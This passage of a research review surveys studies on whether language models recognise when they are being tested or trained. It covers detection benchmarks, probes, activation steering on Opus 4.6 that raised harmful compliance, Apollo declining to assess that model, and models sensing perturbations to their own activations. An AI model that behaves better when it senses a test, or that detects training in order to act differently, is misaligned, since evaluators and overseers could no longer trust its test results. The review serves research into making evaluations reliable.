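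Nayan and colleagues compared these kinds of evidence across a larger group of 37 open-weight models. On part of Needham's benchmark, 24 of them beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714. Chat training mattered more than size, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while ten times as many parameters added about 0.07. The results for Olmo 3 in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* fit this pattern, because the probe could already separate tests from ordinary use in the base model but did so much better after the first stage of chat training.

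Nayan and colleagues then took six measures of evaluation awareness, including classification of transcripts, probe readings and sensitivity to rewording, and checked whether models that scored high on one also scored high on the others. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures showed a significant correlation. They conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly connected abilities, so a single score can't describe it. The data support some separation, but perhaps less than they conclude, because many of these models classified transcripts barely better than chance. Their ranking on that measure was therefore partly noise, which makes real correlations harder to detect.

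### Recognising a test or its format

Tests often have lettered options, complete instructions and no typing errors, while real users write things like "can u fix this". A model could score well on EvalDetectBench by learning what benchmark questions look like, without inferring why someone was asking.

To separate the effects of format and purpose, Devbunova wrote prompts that vary them independently. A real student might paste in a multiple-choice question from a worksheet, and a tester might write a casual message. Nayan and colleagues ran 32 models on 5,733 of these prompts, and the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on Needham's transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models called nearly everything in benchmark format a test, whatever its purpose.

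Neutral paraphrases of questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset also made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even on harsher rewrites that cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence of a real internal distinction that doesn't depend on format. But the rewrites kept each question's meaning, so the probe may have been detecting subject matter.

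The objection probably applies to EvalDetectBench as well, because its tests lean towards short questions and answers and its ordinary agent sessions lean towards coding. The models in its table are far more capable than Gemma 2 9B and may rely on format less, but nobody has published their results on Devbunova's prompts. A model that behaves better whenever it sees lettered options will mislead a tester whether or not it has any concept of a test. But if models respond only to format, testers can fix the problem by rewriting their questions.

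### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying it is a test and from acting on that recognition. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed.

*Value Leakage* measured how far models' own values biased their answers. In one experiment, every prompt began with a note saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models then mentioned the evaluation more often, and their bias fell greatly. Telling a model about a test can therefore change its answers, but the note might simply have made the models more careful, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model works out for itself that it is being tested.

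Other studies looked at models that brought up a test themselves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, which found that such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did. But Aranguri and Bloom concluded the same year that stated awareness makes models look safer than they are. Kaplan's own experiments are closer to Knecht's result. He fine-tuned two small models on harmful medical advice and measured how much worse their answers to other questions became. The questions that looked most like tests revealed the change just as well as the others, though he doesn't rule out that looking like a test has some effect.

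Knecht's finding concerns awareness that a model states, and Opus 4.6 is evidence that a capable model may rarely state it. To study unstated awareness, Anthropic suppressed several directions in Opus 4.6's activations that were associated with being in a test. Suppressing one of them, derived by contrasting a simulated test with an ordinary conversation, made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping with harmful requests. Suppressing the other directions, or control directions derived from unrelated sentences, had much smaller effects.

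Anthropic offers two interpretations of this. Opus 4.6 may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test results suggest. Alternatively, reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. It would then do the same with real users, and the test results would be accurate.

Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards "test", it complied with more harmful requests, and when they pushed towards "real use", it complied with fewer. Perhaps a model takes a request less seriously if the request seems to have no real consequences. Averaged over 35 models, compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% normally, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Since both additions lowered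 compliance, the drop after mentioning a grader may have little to do with awareness of a test.

A tester who sees signs of awareness may therefore not know whether the results are too good, too bad or about right. Apollo Research faced this problem in January 2026, when it tested two early versions of Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo judged that it would need substantial further experiments, and a long time, to learn much about the model's alignment, and declined to give a formal assessment. It stated in the system card that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February without an assessment from Apollo.

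Apollo and the AI Security Institute used different tests and may have had different early versions of the model. Rates of stated awareness vary a lot with both, which could explain why Apollo saw a high rate of remarks while the Institute's rate was 2.3%.

### From noticing a test to noticing a restriction

None of these measurements shows whether a model knows that someone has limited its information. In EvalDetectBench, the right answer depends only on where a transcript came from. A filtered model and its unfiltered comparison model could both score 0.89, and we would learn nothing about the filter from either score. Opus 4.6 likewise didn't need to know about the blocklist to identify BrowseComp. Filtering out text about testing might even make a model worse at recognising tests while giving it one more gap in its knowledge to notice.

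A restriction might still suggest to a model that it is being tested, for example if an agent finds its web access switched off. EvalDetectBench happens to create such a situation. When it replays a coding session, the transcript shows an assistant running commands, but the model reading it no longer has those tools. Li and colleagues asked only whether the session was a test, so we don't know whether any model noticed the mismatch. They could add a question about missing tools and run each session with and without the tools.

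Research on changes inside the model comes somewhat closer to the question. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight open-weight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of the sentences, either by setting some to zero at random (*dropout*) or by adding random noise. They asked the models which sentence had been "perturbed". Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. An inserted concept can push a model towards related words, but random noise has no meaning, so these results are harder to explain that way.

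The team also checked whether models simply tend to choose a disturbed sentence, whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which one was about animals. The models still answered correctly when the disturbance was strong enough for them to locate. In another experiment, the models saw one sentence and had to say whether anything had disturbed it. With no disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength that left ordinary comprehension intact, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise.

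Some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a model that could detect dropout might be able to tell when it was being trained. Fornasiere and colleagues call this *training awareness*, which is a different ability from recognising a test.

This method could be adapted to unlearning. RMU pushes a model's activations for the unwanted subject in a random direction, which is a little like adding noise whenever that subject comes up. Researchers could show an RMU-treated model one sentence about viruses and one about planets, ask which was perturbed, and then ask the original model the same question. If the treated model picked the virus sentence much more often than the original did, it would be detecting a trace of the change to its weights, though it might not know that the change was deliberate. The method wouldn't work for a filtered model, because filtering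 leaves no disturbance to detect.
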